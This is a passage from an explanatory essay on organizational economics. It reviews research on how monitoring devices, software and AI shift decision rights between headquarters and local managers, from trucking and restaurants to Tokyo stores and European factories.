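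*Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) uses Census Bureau surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987, when almost none had either device, and 35,204 in 1992. Over those five years, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1% overall, and from 21.1% to 13.9% among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base. The surveys did not follow the same trucks, so Baker and Hubbard grouped trucks by state, cargo, trailer type and distance. They then compared changes in ownership between groups where the devices spread quickly and groups where they did not.

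Driver ownership of trucks fell more where more trucks got monitoring devices. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the overall decline in driver ownership to the devices. The link was strongest on long hauls, where drivers have the most room to speed and rest, and was also stronger for trailers that can usually pick up a return load, where an owner's right to refuse causes the most trouble.

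Fuel records show the same pattern. On long hauls, a trip recorder was associated with 0.29 more miles per gallon for company drivers but only 0.13 more for drivers who owned their trucks and so already had a reason to drive carefully. The 0.16 difference was worth about $620 a year for a truck covering 100,000 miles, with fuel at $1 a gallon.

Companies chose which trucks to equip, so other changes in the business could explain part of the pattern. However, Baker and Hubbard got similar results when they used the type of cargo to predict which trucks would have the devices. Short hauls moved in the opposite direction, which they attributed to how they had grouped the trucks. In a simpler calculation across all the groups, the effects were close to zero.

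If the main trucking estimates are right, better verification moved a decision right from the driver to the company, whereas the packaging company gives its regional manager more discretion when it drops its cap on discounts. The two cases differ in why the agent originally had the right. The regional manager decides on discounts because he knows the customer. The driver could refuse loads because he owned the truck, and he owned it because that was the only way to make him look after it. Once the company could check his driving, it no longer needed him to own the truck, and without ownership he lost the right to refuse loads.

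Ownership is only a partial measure of what drivers decided, though. The surveys show who could refuse a load, but not who chose the route, speed or break times, and company drivers with recorders may have had less say over all three.

### The same devices and the drivers' other work

Some truck drivers seem to have been given more to do because their work could be checked afterwards. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) studies how manufacturers and other shippers choose between using their own trucks and hiring a carrier. Shippers' own drivers more often unload, sort and store the goods, as well as drive, than carriers' drivers do. This makes them hard to supervise, since a driver can unload slowly and make up the time by speeding. A trip recorder shows how long he spent at each stop, so it should make these wider jobs easier to manage and lead shippers to use their own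 trucks more.

The data covered 1987, 1992 and 1997. Where the share of trucks with trip recorders was 20 percentage points higher, the share of freight trucks in shippers' own fleets rose by about 2 points more than elsewhere. Nearly all of this increase came from trucks carrying cargo that drivers can usefully handle, such as packaged food, and there was no effect for raw materials and bulky goods. By contrast, replacing recorders with vehicle management systems on 20% of trucks was associated with a shift of about 3 points toward hired carriers, who specialize in finding the next load and gain the most from knowing where a truck is.

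The surveys did not ask what drivers did at each stop, so the wider jobs are a prediction supported only indirectly, by the ownership figures. The devices each kind of fleet bought also fit this prediction. *Why Are Process Monitoring Technologies Valuable?* (Hubbard, 1998) had already separated the devices' benefits for drivers' incentives from their benefits for coordination. Hubbard's later work, which Baker and Hubbard cite, reports that in 1992, 8.8% of trucks in shippers' fleets had trip recorders and 5.8% had vehicle management systems, compared with 6.5% and 15.4% of hired carriers' trucks.

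The larger gains in productivity came from better dispatching. *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (Hubbard 2003) compared trucks with and without the devices in 1997, allowing for how many weeks of the year each truck was in use. Trucks with vehicle management systems drove 13% more loaded miles, against about 2% more for those with trip recorders. Hubbard estimated that the systems had raised the industry's use of its trucks by 3.3%, worth about $16 billion a year. The systems let dispatchers redirect a half-full truck to a new customer at once, where before they often had to wait for distant drivers to stop and phone in every three or four hours.

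Hubbard compared dispatchers to office managers who allocate resources, and he said in Chicago Booth's *The Wireless Revolution* that information "empowers dispatchers to make better decisions". The dispatchers, who already assigned the loads, received the new information and gained real authority over a truck's next move while it was still on the road. They ranked above the drivers but well below the top of the company, so this centralized decisions by one level.

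### Checking for theft in restaurants

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied software that only checked work. It searched restaurants' sales records for signs of theft by servers, such as suspicious cancellations after a customer had paid in cash, and reported them to managers. Restaurants installed it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it.

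Theft fell and revenue rose. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently rather than from managers replacing thieves. Revenue probably rose because servers who could no longer steal put more effort into selling food and drink, which brought them tips.

This is close to a pure monitoring model. Everyone already knew that theft was wrong, so managers could stop it without learning anything about how to serve a table. Servers still decided what to recommend. However, the study does not show that managers let servers make any new decisions, and the chains chose when to install the software. It is also unclear how much of the rise in revenue came from honest effort by former thieves and how much came from everyone working harder because they might be watched.

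### When the tool for checking can also be used to decide

Suppose the packaging company raises its cap on discounts and wants the change to last. It needs a profit figure that managers cannot easily inflate, or they will focus on what it measures and neglect the rest. Managers must still know things that headquarters does not, or headquarters might as well make the decisions itself. Stepping in must also remain difficult enough that the head of sales does so only for large mistakes.

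Software that reads every call helps with the first of these, because it catches the free repairs that the accounts miss. It weakens the other two, because headquarters can use the transcripts to learn what the customer wants before the manager has signed anything, as well as to find hidden promises afterwards.

The manager also used to have more say when decisions were urgent. In another version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss investigates a proposal only after receiving it, and each day she spends investigating delays the profit. The less time she has, the more readily she approves the proposal without checking. So when a customer wanted an answer by the end of the day, the manager decided. If a summary takes seconds to produce, the boss can look into even the most urgent request without losing the sale.

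Trucking companies had a similar choice between trip recorders, which let them check a truck's trips afterwards, and vehicle management systems, which also let them direct the truck. Between 1992 and 1997 the share of trucks with only a trip recorder hardly changed, while the share with vehicle management systems more than doubled. Baker and Hubbard's interviews and the trade press suggested that the recorder share held steady because new buyers offset the companies that upgraded to vehicle management systems.

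The packaging company could try to keep the two uses apart by releasing the summaries only after a contract is signed, or by sending them to the finance department, which has no say over discounts. This works only if the head of sales cannot get them early by asking, and she will want to ask whenever a big order is at stake.

When a boss intervenes in a manager's decisions, she also damages the measure that made delegation possible. Aghion and Tirole point out that the more a principal intervenes, the less the outcome depends on what the agent did. If she changes the terms of a third of the manager's offers, for example, the year-end profit on his orders reflects her judgement as well as his, and a bonus based on that profit pays him partly for her decisions.

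## Should headquarters decide once local knowledge can be copied?

The head of sales leaves most discounts to her regional managers because they know the customers. That reason weakens if software can copy their knowledge to headquarters. Economists who study this possibility start from an argument made more than eighty years ago.

### Why Hayek left decisions to the person on the spot

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a central board could not plan a whole economy. He accepted that a board of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that it could not have "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle, who has surplus stock, or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change from day to day and are useful only if somebody who knows them can act on them quickly.

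He also objected that such facts would reach the board as statistics. Compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and the decision may depend on those details. The packaging company's monthly report might show that a region lost four orders, but not that one customer's machine had broken down and his plant could not wait.

AI weakens the objection about statistics more than the one about time and place. A language model can send headquarters a customer's own words instead of an average within seconds, but only if the customer left a record.

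Hayek thought that the person on the spot needs to know what is happening elsewhere to decide well, and he saw the price system as the solution. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize on it without knowing why. Hayek also allowed for someone else to decide with the active cooperation of the person who has the local knowledge. A head of sales who asks her managers for reports depends on that cooperation, and the managers may not report honestly.

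### A model of who should own what

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can do all the cognitive work that people can do. They use a theory of ownership that the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s and 1990s. In one example, a headquarters runs a café brand and two managers run a café each. All three put effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the earnings, and each party's share depends partly on what it could earn without the others. Whoever owns the shop and the ovens can withhold them, and so gets a larger share and has more reason to make the effort.

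The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ, at least 1, measures how much more an extra bit of effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is the yield of a manager's effort when he works alone, as a fraction of its yield when he works with headquarters.

Suppose that an extra week spent learning local tastes adds $1,000 to what one café earns with headquarters' help. Let λ be 1.5 and α be 0.1, so the same week adds $1,500 if headquarters directs both cafés and $100 if the manager has to run his café alone. The model's bargaining rule, the Shapley value, pays each party the average of what he would add across every order in which the parties could join. For the manager, it gives a weight of one sixth to the case where he works with headquarters but not the other manager, and one half to the case where he works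 without headquarters. The case where all three work together counts the same whoever owns the cafés.

If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager gets a sixth of $1,500, or $250. He gets nothing for the second case because he has no ovens. If he owns his café, he gets a sixth of $1,000 plus half of $100, or $217, so he works harder as a manager than as an owner. With α at 0.3, he would get $317 as an owner and should keep the café.

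In general, central ownership gives the manager more reason to work when λ/6 exceeds 1/6 + α/2, that is, when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to work when it owns the cafés. The first proposition is that if the condition holds, all three work harder under central ownership and together earn more.

The second adds Hayek's point. Suppose that a café is worthless without somebody who knows the neighbourhood, and that only its manager can have that knowledge. If headquarters owns both cafés but has an agreement with only one manager, it can do nothing with the other café, so the gain from directing them together no longer affects the bargaining. The manager gets a sixth of $1,000, or $167, if headquarters owns his café, and still $217 if he owns it. Headquarters works equally hard either way. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large λ is.

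Once AI can copy the knowledge, headquarters can own it along with the ovens, and the first condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list three ways AI makes knowledge easier to copy. It turns paper and speech into searchable records, picks up experts' habits from traces such as transcripts, and finds patterns that no person had noticed. Only a shopkeeper used to know that a certain customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but now a distant retailer with the sales data can know it too.

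### Headquarters' capacity to think

Copied knowledge is useless to a headquarters that has no time to consider it. In the third proposition there are N local units, and headquarters can process at most K of them in each round of decisions. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are ten cafés, with α = 0.1 and λ = 1.5. The bracket comes to 1.12. For central ownership to be better, λ must exceed 2.24 if headquarters can process five cafés, but only 1.12 if it can process all ten. At λ = 1.5, the condition first holds at eight cafés, so an AI system that raises headquarters' capacity from five to eight makes central ownership better, even though the cafés themselves haven't changed.

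Much of this fall comes from the harsh assumption that a café headquarters owns but doesn't get round to contributes nothing when headquarters and its manager bargain, as if it had closed for the day. If neglected cafés kept running at their ordinary value, λ would have to exceed only 1.24 at K = 5, and λ = 1.5 would be enough from K = 3 onward. Limited attention would then be a much lower barrier to centralization, and removing the limit would change fewer decisions.

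All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because they leave out the extra effort that headquarters makes as an owner. So if λ falls short, the managers should not necessarily own their cafés. If that effort matters a great deal, for instance because headquarters designs the menu for every café, central ownership could be better even at λ = 1.1.

The model is also about who owns assets. An owner decides whatever the contracts leave open, but a company can move decision rights without selling anything. The packaging company's regional manager owns nothing that he could withhold, and the company can raise or lower his cap on discounts while it keeps all the assets. The model therefore applies to him only by analogy. It better fits a café franchisee, or the truck driver who had the right to refuse a load because he owned his truck.

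Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite as evidence central control at companies such as Mrs. Fields and Walmart, and the growing size of the largest firms. The four biggest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% now. This fits the prediction of larger firms, but market share does not show who makes decisions inside a firm, since a chain with a thousand stores may let each store manager set prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves call for research on whether companies that adopt AI move authority toward the top.

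### Copying in the other direction

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replied that headquarters also has knowledge worth copying. In a restaurant franchise, headquarters' knowledge of marketing and supply chains is hard to write down, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge easy to copy, the restaurant owner can forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers himself, and may no longer need the franchise.

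Goldfarb adds that AI lets one person do what used to take a department, citing an innovation challenge in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He also doubts that coordination requires common ownership. Sellers on Amazon's marketplace or Shopify get logistics, payments and analytics from the platform and still make their own business decisions.

All this depends on AI spreading widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, a faster start than computers or the internet had. Goldfarb expects the spread to continue if several AI developers keep competing and regulators allow open models, which anybody can download and run. He does not assume wide adoption would be good, since the same tools also help people launch cyberattacks.

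Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that their logic can favor local ownership instead if headquarters' information becomes easy to copy. They maintain that central ownership will still be better where the units depend heavily on each other, with λ high and α low. But Goldfarb's argument is largely that AI will raise α. If the café manager's copy of headquarters' know-how lifts his α from 0.1 to 0.3, the λ that central ownership of two cafés requires rises from 1.3 to 1.9, so a λ of 1.5 is no longer enough.

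λ might change as well, depending on where the gain from coordination comes from. If headquarters adds value because it has a better forecast of demand, it can send the forecast to every café. If it adds value because somebody has to choose which of two cafés gets the only spare oven, both managers can have the same information and still disagree. Copying removes the first advantage and leaves the second, and a company that wants to know which way AI will push it could start by sorting its central decisions into these two kinds.

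In their workshop slides, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply "Maybe" to the point about AI empowering the periphery, and cite studies in which one AI agent did better than several working together. These studies tested language models in 2025, and agents now work in large teams. The studies also have little bearing on whether a café manager with AI needs a headquarters. As evidence of centralization, the slides include a story from a co-founder of Gamma, an AI company, about a product manager who built his own analytics system without asking a data team. This looks more like an example of Goldfarb's point, since the product manager got his answer without going through a central department.

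Both sides also cite Sam Altman's forecast of billion-dollar companies with a single employee as support. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count such a company as centralized because one person decides everything. Goldfarb counts it as radically decentralized because that person would once have needed a large corporation to do the same work. They disagree partly about what to measure. One person holds all the authority inside the company, but an economy with many such companies has more people in charge of a business.

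### Where local decisions may survive

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several forces that work against their own conclusion. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a salesperson reads in a customer's face. AI systems that learn from past records also do worse on rare cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these human advantages to shrink and to remain mainly in unusual situations.

Communication delays would remain even if AI made every decision. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program next to the exchange reacts sooner than one in another city. It is also impossible to write a contract that covers everything an AI agent might run into, so whoever deploys it may have to let it decide unforeseen cases itself.

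Law and preferences can also keep decisions local where central control would be cheaper. Privacy rules may stop a company from pooling its data, merger rules may stop it from buying its rivals, and licensing rules may require a physician or a pilot to make the decision. People may also insist that a human judge pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the share of the economy covered by such exceptions to shrink, though not steadily. Local decisions may do better in turbulent periods, when somebody has to act before headquarters understands what is happening.

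### What a boss can learn by asking

In the Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model, headquarters receives local knowledge complete and true once it can be copied. Until recently, a boss usually had to ask someone whose answer depended partly on his own interests. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared asking a better-informed agent for reports with letting him decide, and found that the principal should let the agent decide unless their interests differ a lot relative to how uncertain she is.

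Suppose the best discount for the company is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 20%, depending on facts that only the regional manager knows, and he always wants to give 2 percentage points more. Suppose too that the cost of a wrong discount rises with the square of the error.

If the head of sales acts on the figure the manager reports, he will add 2 points to it. She knows this and subtracts 2, so he adds 4, and his exact figures soon tell her nothing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that only vague reports can be credible in such a situation. Here, the manager can credibly tell her only whether the best discount is above or below 6%, and she then grants 13% if it is above and 3% if it is below. When the best discount is exactly 6%, he would like to give 8%, which is equally far from 3% and 13%, so he gains nothing by lying. The discount she grants is typically 3.5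 points away from the best one.

If she lets him decide, every discount is 2 points too high. That is a smaller error than 3.5 points, so she should delegate. She should do so as long as his bias is below about 5.8 points. At that level, giving every customer a 10% discount would serve the company just as well.

AI that reads the manager's calls changes this comparison because she no longer has to take his word. Suppose the software estimates the best discount from the transcripts. She should decide for herself if its typical error is below 2 points, the size of his bias, even if it understands the customer less well than he does. The more closely managers share the company's aims, the more accurate the software must be before the company gains from taking decisions back.

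A salesperson can still influence the transcripts. He can prompt a customer to mention a rival's price, or settle delicate points off the record over lunch. The more he does this, the more the transcripts reflect what he wants his manager to see. And if she decides every discount, he has less reason to find out what the customer needs, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

Later research limits Dessein's result. *Informational control and organizational design* reverses it for a principal who can restrict how precisely the agent learns the facts, as a company might by controlling which data its managers see. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the agent chooses what to learn. An agent with the right to decide learns which option suits him best. If he must persuade the principal instead, she discounts advice based on such knowledge, which can give him a reason to learn things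 useful to both of them.

Dessein also found that a principal who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The packaging company's rule that the head of sales must approve discounts above 10% is a veto of this kind. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes the finding, because a veto can deter an agent from proposing poor projects that he would carry out under full delegation. The manager is more likely to hold back a poor proposal if he expects the head of sales to have the transcript.

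### When local decisions have to fit together

Coordination is the main advantage of headquarters in the café model. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) found in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* that a greater need for coordination does not always favour headquarters.

Suppose the packaging company has one division that makes machines for food producers and another that makes them for drug companies. Each wants a design that suits its own customers, but the company saves money if the two designs share parts. Let θ₁ be the design the first division's customers need and d₁ the design it builds. The division loses (d₁ − θ₁)² because its design does not fit its customers and δ(d₁ − d₂)² because it differs from the other division's design, where δ measures how much coordination matters. The second division's losses have the same form. Each manager knows only his own customers.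 He gives weight q to his own division's profit and 1 − q to the other's, where q is between one half and one. Headquarters gives equal weight to both divisions, but it learns about customers only from the managers' reports.

A manager who reports to headquarters expects it to impose a compromise, so he exaggerates how unusual his customers are. With q = 0.6 and δ = 1, he wants headquarters to believe that their needs are 12.5% further from the average than they are. This rises to 19% if coordination becomes ten times as important. When managers instead talk to each other and decide for themselves, the same change makes them more honest, because each has more reason to listen to the other. The exaggeration they prefer falls from 26% to 21%.

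As a result, the managers should decide whenever q is below 17/28, or about 0.61, however much coordination matters. Headquarters should decide only if the managers strongly favour their own divisions and coordination matters enough. Alonso and colleagues compare this with General Motors in the 1920s, where its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee for the divisions' engineers to exchange information but did not change the divisions' authority.

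If headquarters reads the divisions' records instead of asking the managers, their exaggeration no longer matters. Alonso and colleagues show that a perfectly informed headquarters would earn the highest possible profit. Their formulas give the losses below for δ = 1, on a scale where 1 is the loss if both designs ignore what customers need.

| Weight on own division, q | Managers report, headquarters decides | Managers talk and decide | Headquarters sees all the facts and decides | Managers see all the facts and decide |
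|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.402 |
| 0.8 | 0.446 | 0.458 | 0.400 | 0.418 |

No arrangement gets below 0.400, because two designs cannot both fit their customers perfectly and share all their parts. Headquarters with full information reaches 0.400 however biased the managers are, so a company gains most from reading the records when its managers strongly favour their own divisions.

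But the company can also show the records to both managers. At q = 0.6 they then achieve 0.402, nearly as much as central control would. At q = 0.8 they achieve 0.418, which is still better than either arrangement that relies on reports. Cheap AI can thus solve the problem of dishonest reports without changing who decides.

Headquarters also needs very good records. If the software captured 90% of the variation in what customers need, and headquarters relied on it alone, the loss would be 0.46. In the first row, that is much worse than letting the managers talk and decide, and in the second it is slightly worse.

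### A test in twelve Japanese stores

Headquarters often has some information of its own. *Coordination and Organization Design* (Dessein, Lo and Minami, 2021) models a headquarters that learns about local events independently, though less precisely than the local manager. In this model, a more turbulent local market favours delegation when the units need little coordination, and centralization when they need a lot. *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2014) had already shown that a centralized firm can adapt better to local information than a decentralized one, even when local managers know more and have almost no conflict of interest.

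Dessein and colleagues tested their model on 168 department managers in one large retailer's twelve general stores around Tokyo. They measured a manager's authority by counting how many of fifteen tasks, such as pricing, training and e-commerce, were part of her job. Managers with less predictable sales had more tasks if their jobs needed a moderate amount of coordination with other departments, and fewer if they needed a lot. The reduction came only from the five tasks that need the most coordination, including marketing and customer service. Averaged over all the managers, unpredictable sales had no clear link with authority.

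They also compared each department manager's experience with her superior's, reasoning that a less experienced superior finds it harder to judge what is happening in the department. The more experienced a manager was relative to her superior, the more tasks she had, whether or not her job needed much coordination. If that reasoning is right, software that helps superiors understand the fish counter should lead them to give its manager fewer tasks. But the comparison comes from one company, and experienced managers may have more tasks simply because they are better at them.

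## What did earlier waves of information technology do to decision rights?

In 1958, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast in the *Harvard Business Review* that computers would return authority to the top of the company. Other writers came to expect the same, and Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993) set out the reasoning in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*. Middle managers spent much of their time carrying information between executives and the people who ran operations. If computers carried it instead, executives could bypass them. A few middle managers would join the top group and most would move down into routine work, leaving the company shaped like an hourglass, with few people in the middle.

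For a quarter of a century, little of this happened. Zannetos and Sertel (1970) surveyed the debate in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* and found that people had argued for almost every possible effect of computers on organizations. Scott Morton and Rockart (1983), in *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*, found scattered changes in a few organizations but no large ones. This did not surprise them, because the first business computers did the accounts and those of the later 1960s took orders and tracked production. Both sped up paperwork but gave executives little new information. Scott Morton and Rockart expected more from the systems of the early 1980s, which let managers search the data themselves and send it to one another.

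Pinsonneault and Kraemer collected sixteen studies of how computers had affected middle managers. Seven pointed towards fewer middle managers or more central control. In interviews at 19 insurance companies, Whisler found that computers had removed levels of management and centralized decisions. The other nine pointed the opposite way. At a shoe manufacturer, computerized planning cut the clerical staff by 17% and raised the number of managers by more than 22%. In 53 state employment agencies, automation relieved the lowest-level managers of routine tasks. Their superiors noticed that they had spare time and delegated some of their own decisions to them, which freed the superiors to take on work from the level above.

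Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the nine studies were the stronger group because they covered more industries and used more systematic methods, but they did not side with either group. They attributed the disagreement mostly to who controlled the computers. A study of 110 New Jersey manufacturers had found that firms with computers in their plants tended to be decentralized, while firms with computers at head office tended to be centralized. Pinsonneault and Kraemer argued that executives who control computing will use it to remove middle managers, especially those who mostly relay information, while middle managers who control it will use it to get rid of their dull tasks and enlarge their departments.

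They tried the idea out on one gas distributor with 1,400 employees, where top management controlled both the computers and most other decisions. The company had cut its middle managers, as they expected. But its market had opened to competitors in 1986 and its profits then fell until 1990, which would give most companies a reason to cut managers.

### A hierarchy of problem solvers

Computers make it easier both to look something up and to ask somebody else, but nearly all these studies treat computing as a single thing. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference. A century ago an ambassador could decide matters of war and peace because asking his government took too long. Now he can ask, so he decides little. A nurse, by contrast, can now diagnose and treat many complaints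 that once needed a doctor, because she can look up the necessary information.

The theory behind this comes from *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000), which describes a firm as a hierarchy of problem solvers, in which workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists.

Suppose the packaging company also repairs the machines it sells. A technician can learn to fix a fault, which takes training, or phone a specialist, which takes the specialist's time. Technicians should learn to fix the common faults. A technician who learned to fix a rare one would go most of the year without using that knowledge, while a specialist who helps many technicians would use it every week.

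Let z be the share of all kinds of fault that a technician learns, starting with the commonest, and let F(z) be the share of actual breakdowns that those kinds account for. Learning every kind would cost a per month. A technician who asked about every breakdown would take up a fraction h of a specialist's month, and a specialist costs M per month. The cost of knowledge and advice per technician is then

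a·z + h·(1 − F(z))·M

and it is lowest where

a = f(z)·h·M

Here f(z) measures the frequency of the last kind of fault he learns. He should stop learning when the next kind is so rare that training him for it would cost more than the specialist's time it would save. Dividing both sides by h·M shows that, for a given M, the stopping point depends only on the ratio of a to h.

In this example, a specialist costs $10,000 a month, full training costs $2,000 a month, and h is a quarter. The frequency of faults falls steadily from the most common kind to the rarest, with f(z) = 2(1 − z), so the most common 60% of kinds cause 84% of breakdowns. The table shows the cheapest arrangement at these costs and when one or both halve.

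| | Kinds of fault a technician learns | Breakdowns he passes up | Technicians per specialist | Monthly cost per technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 16% | 25 | $1,600 |
| Knowledge costs half as much | 80% | 4% | 100 | $900 |
| Asking costs half as much | 20% | 64% | 12.5 | $1,200 |
| Both cost half as much | 60% | 16% | 50 | $800 |

A searchable manual on a tablet might halve the cost of knowledge. Technicians then fix 96% of breakdowns themselves, and each specialist can support four times as many technicians. A video link that lets the specialist see the machine might halve the cost of asking. Technicians then learn only the simplest repairs and ask about everything else. The specialist's span of control shrinks in this example, but it doesn't always, because he gets more questions and spends less time on each.

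Everyone in this model shares the same aims, so the technician never invents a difficult fault to avoid work, and the specialist has no reason to watch him. Unlike the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, the specialist makes a decision himself only when that costs less than teaching the technician to make it.

### A thousand factories

Bloom and colleagues tested the model on manufacturers. In the summer of 2006, a team from the London School of Economics phoned plant managers at firms with between 50 and 5,000 employees. The managers did not know the interviewers were scoring their answers. Bloom and colleagues then matched 950 of these firms, in the United States and seven European countries, with records from Harte-Hanks, a company that tracks businesses' hardware and software to help technology suppliers find customers.

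Bloom and colleagues measured a plant manager's autonomy with four questions. One was how much the manager could spend on equipment without asking corporate headquarters. The other three were about who actually decided on hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing, whatever the company's rules said. Answers to these three ranged from 1 (headquarters) to 5 (the plant manager). To measure workers' autonomy, they asked who set the pace of work and who allocated tasks. They counted workers as autonomous only if workers mostly decided both, which was true in fewer than 8% of cases.

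Bloom and colleagues looked at three technologies. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a firm's orders, stocks, production and finances into one database. If a fire closes a filter supplier, a plant manager with ERP can see how many filters are left and which orders need them soonest, and can reschedule production himself. Software for computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) does something similar for people on the shop floor. Bloom and colleagues treated both as making knowledge easier to get. The third technology, an intranet, makes it easier to ask others. In their data, this meant leased lines or similar links between a firm's sites.

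The results mostly fit the model. Plant managers' autonomy was 0.19 standard deviations higher in firms with ERP than in similar firms without it, and 0.19 standard deviations lower in firms with an intranet. CAD/CAM raised the probability that workers were autonomous by about 10 percentage points, and plant managers in firms that used it had about 28% more people reporting directly to them. Firms with an intranet also had less worker autonomy and a tiny difference in the number of people reporting to plant managers, but both results could be due to chance.

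Only about 3% of the sample used CAD/CAM, so the findings for it rest on few firms. About a third had ERP and a third had an intranet, so those estimates are firmer, but not large. Raising the share of firms with ERP by 20 percentage points would raise average autonomy by about 0.04 standard deviations. Bloom and colleagues call this substantial because they would expect about the same change from a 38% increase in the share of employees with a degree. It is still modest for a system that is typically a manufacturer's largest investment in information technology.

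The directions of the two effects are more informative than their sizes, because one technology pushed decisions down and the other pushed them up, which neither of two possible explanations predicts. If computers changed authority mainly by making it easier for units to coordinate, both ERP and intranets should have helped plant managers settle matters among themselves without headquarters. If they worked mainly by informing headquarters, both should have centralized decisions. Bloom and colleagues also checked firms where coordination should matter more, such as multinationals and firms that operate in several industries, and found no clear difference.

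But a company that already wants to run its plants from headquarters may buy an intranet for that purpose. Bloom and colleagues therefore used the price of a leased line, which a manufacturer cannot choose. Lines cost much more in some countries than in others because governments had opened their telephone markets at different speeds. A high price should matter most in industries that rely heavily on intranets, so they compared those industries with others, both in countries with expensive lines, such as Poland, and in countries with cheaper ones, such as Sweden. Where lines were expensive, firms in intranet-heavy industries were less likely to have an intranet, and their plant managers had more autonomy.

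The test supports the direction of the effect but not its size. It implies that an intranet lowers a plant manager's autonomy by 2.8 standard deviations, an estimate that is about fifteen times the simple one and has a wide margin of error.

Their test for ERP has the same weakness. The leading supplier, SAP, was founded in 1972 in Walldorf, a small town near Heidelberg, and firms close to the town were more likely to use ERP. Plant managers in continental Europe had less autonomy the farther they were from Walldorf. Distance predicted use of SAP's software but not of its rivals', which suggests that distance captures the spread of SAP. However, the test covered only 165 plants, and the implied effect was ten times the simple estimate.

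ERP may have led companies to give plant managers more decisions partly by making those managers easier to check. In a survey of German and Polish manufacturers, about three-quarters of the IT managers said that ERP gave managers more and better information, and only about a third said that it sped up instructions from the top. They rated it about equally useful to top and middle management. Headquarters could therefore see more too, yet plant managers made more of the decisions. This fits Garicano's model, but it also fits Prendergast's argument that a company delegates when it can measure results. When Bloom and colleagues controlled for how much of a plant manager's pay came as a bonus, their estimates barely changed. They call this a crude test, because a company can hold a manager to his results without paying him a bonus.

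### Which firms delegated

An earlier study of about 300 large American companies, published by Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt in 2002, found that those using more computing also tended to employ more skilled people and to organize work in teams that made more of their own decisions. Computers added more to output in companies that had reorganized this way. But the survey recorded how each company organized its work only once, in the mid-1990s, so it is hard to say whether computers led to delegation or suited companies that already delegated.

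Bloom and colleagues took their two questions about workers' autonomy from that survey. They found no clear link between the number of computers per employee and plant managers' autonomy. Garicano's model would predict this, since a computer makes it easier both to acquire knowledge and to ask others.

Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and three colleagues studied in 2007 which firms delegate while a new technology is spreading. In their theory, headquarters has only public information, including how other firms have fared with the technology. Suppose the packaging company installs a new kind of robotic welder, and the plant manager reports that it cannot reach the promised speed. If fifty similar factories have run the same robot for years, headquarters can check his claim against their results. If his factory is the first, only he knows whether the claim is true, and headquarters does better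 to let him decide how to use the robot, even though he may favour his own convenience.

The theory predicts more delegation in firms close to the technological frontier, in firms in varied industries, where other firms' experience is a poor guide, and in young firms, which have little history to learn from. Data on French and British firms in the 1990s matched all three predictions. These are correlations, and young firms at the frontier differ from others in many ways. The theory also implies that delegation may fade as a technology matures, because headquarters learns what to expect from it.

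### Flatter companies with busier chief executives

Many people had expected computers to reduce layers of management, and large American companies did remove layers between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. In a 2006 article, Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf traced reporting lines at more than 300 of these companies. The average chief executive went from about four direct reports to about seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter. Division heads also received more of their pay in long-term incentives. Rajan and Wulf thought authority might be moving down to them.

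Wulf later argued that decision-making had often moved up. In *The Flattened Firm* (2012), she drew on interviews with executives and evidence of how chief executives used their time. Companies had removed management layers on the promise of pushing decisions down, but she found that flattened firms could have more control and decision-making at the top. Their chief executives had begun dealing directly with more people and had become more involved in those people's work.

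Aghion and Tirole's analysis would suggest the opposite, since a boss with more subordinates has less time to interfere with each. Both findings can hold if a chief executive takes on more direct reports because she wants to be involved and gives up other work to make time for it. In that case, her span widens because she has decided to intervene more, and an outsider can infer little from it about who decides.

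Computers may not have caused the flattening. Maria Guadalupe and Wulf used the free-trade agreement between the United States and Canada, which took effect in 1989, to study the effect of competition. Companies whose industries faced more new competition removed more layers of management and gave their chief executives more direct reports. Cheaper communication may have helped these companies run with fewer layers, but competition also grew tougher in the same years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that technology played a role.

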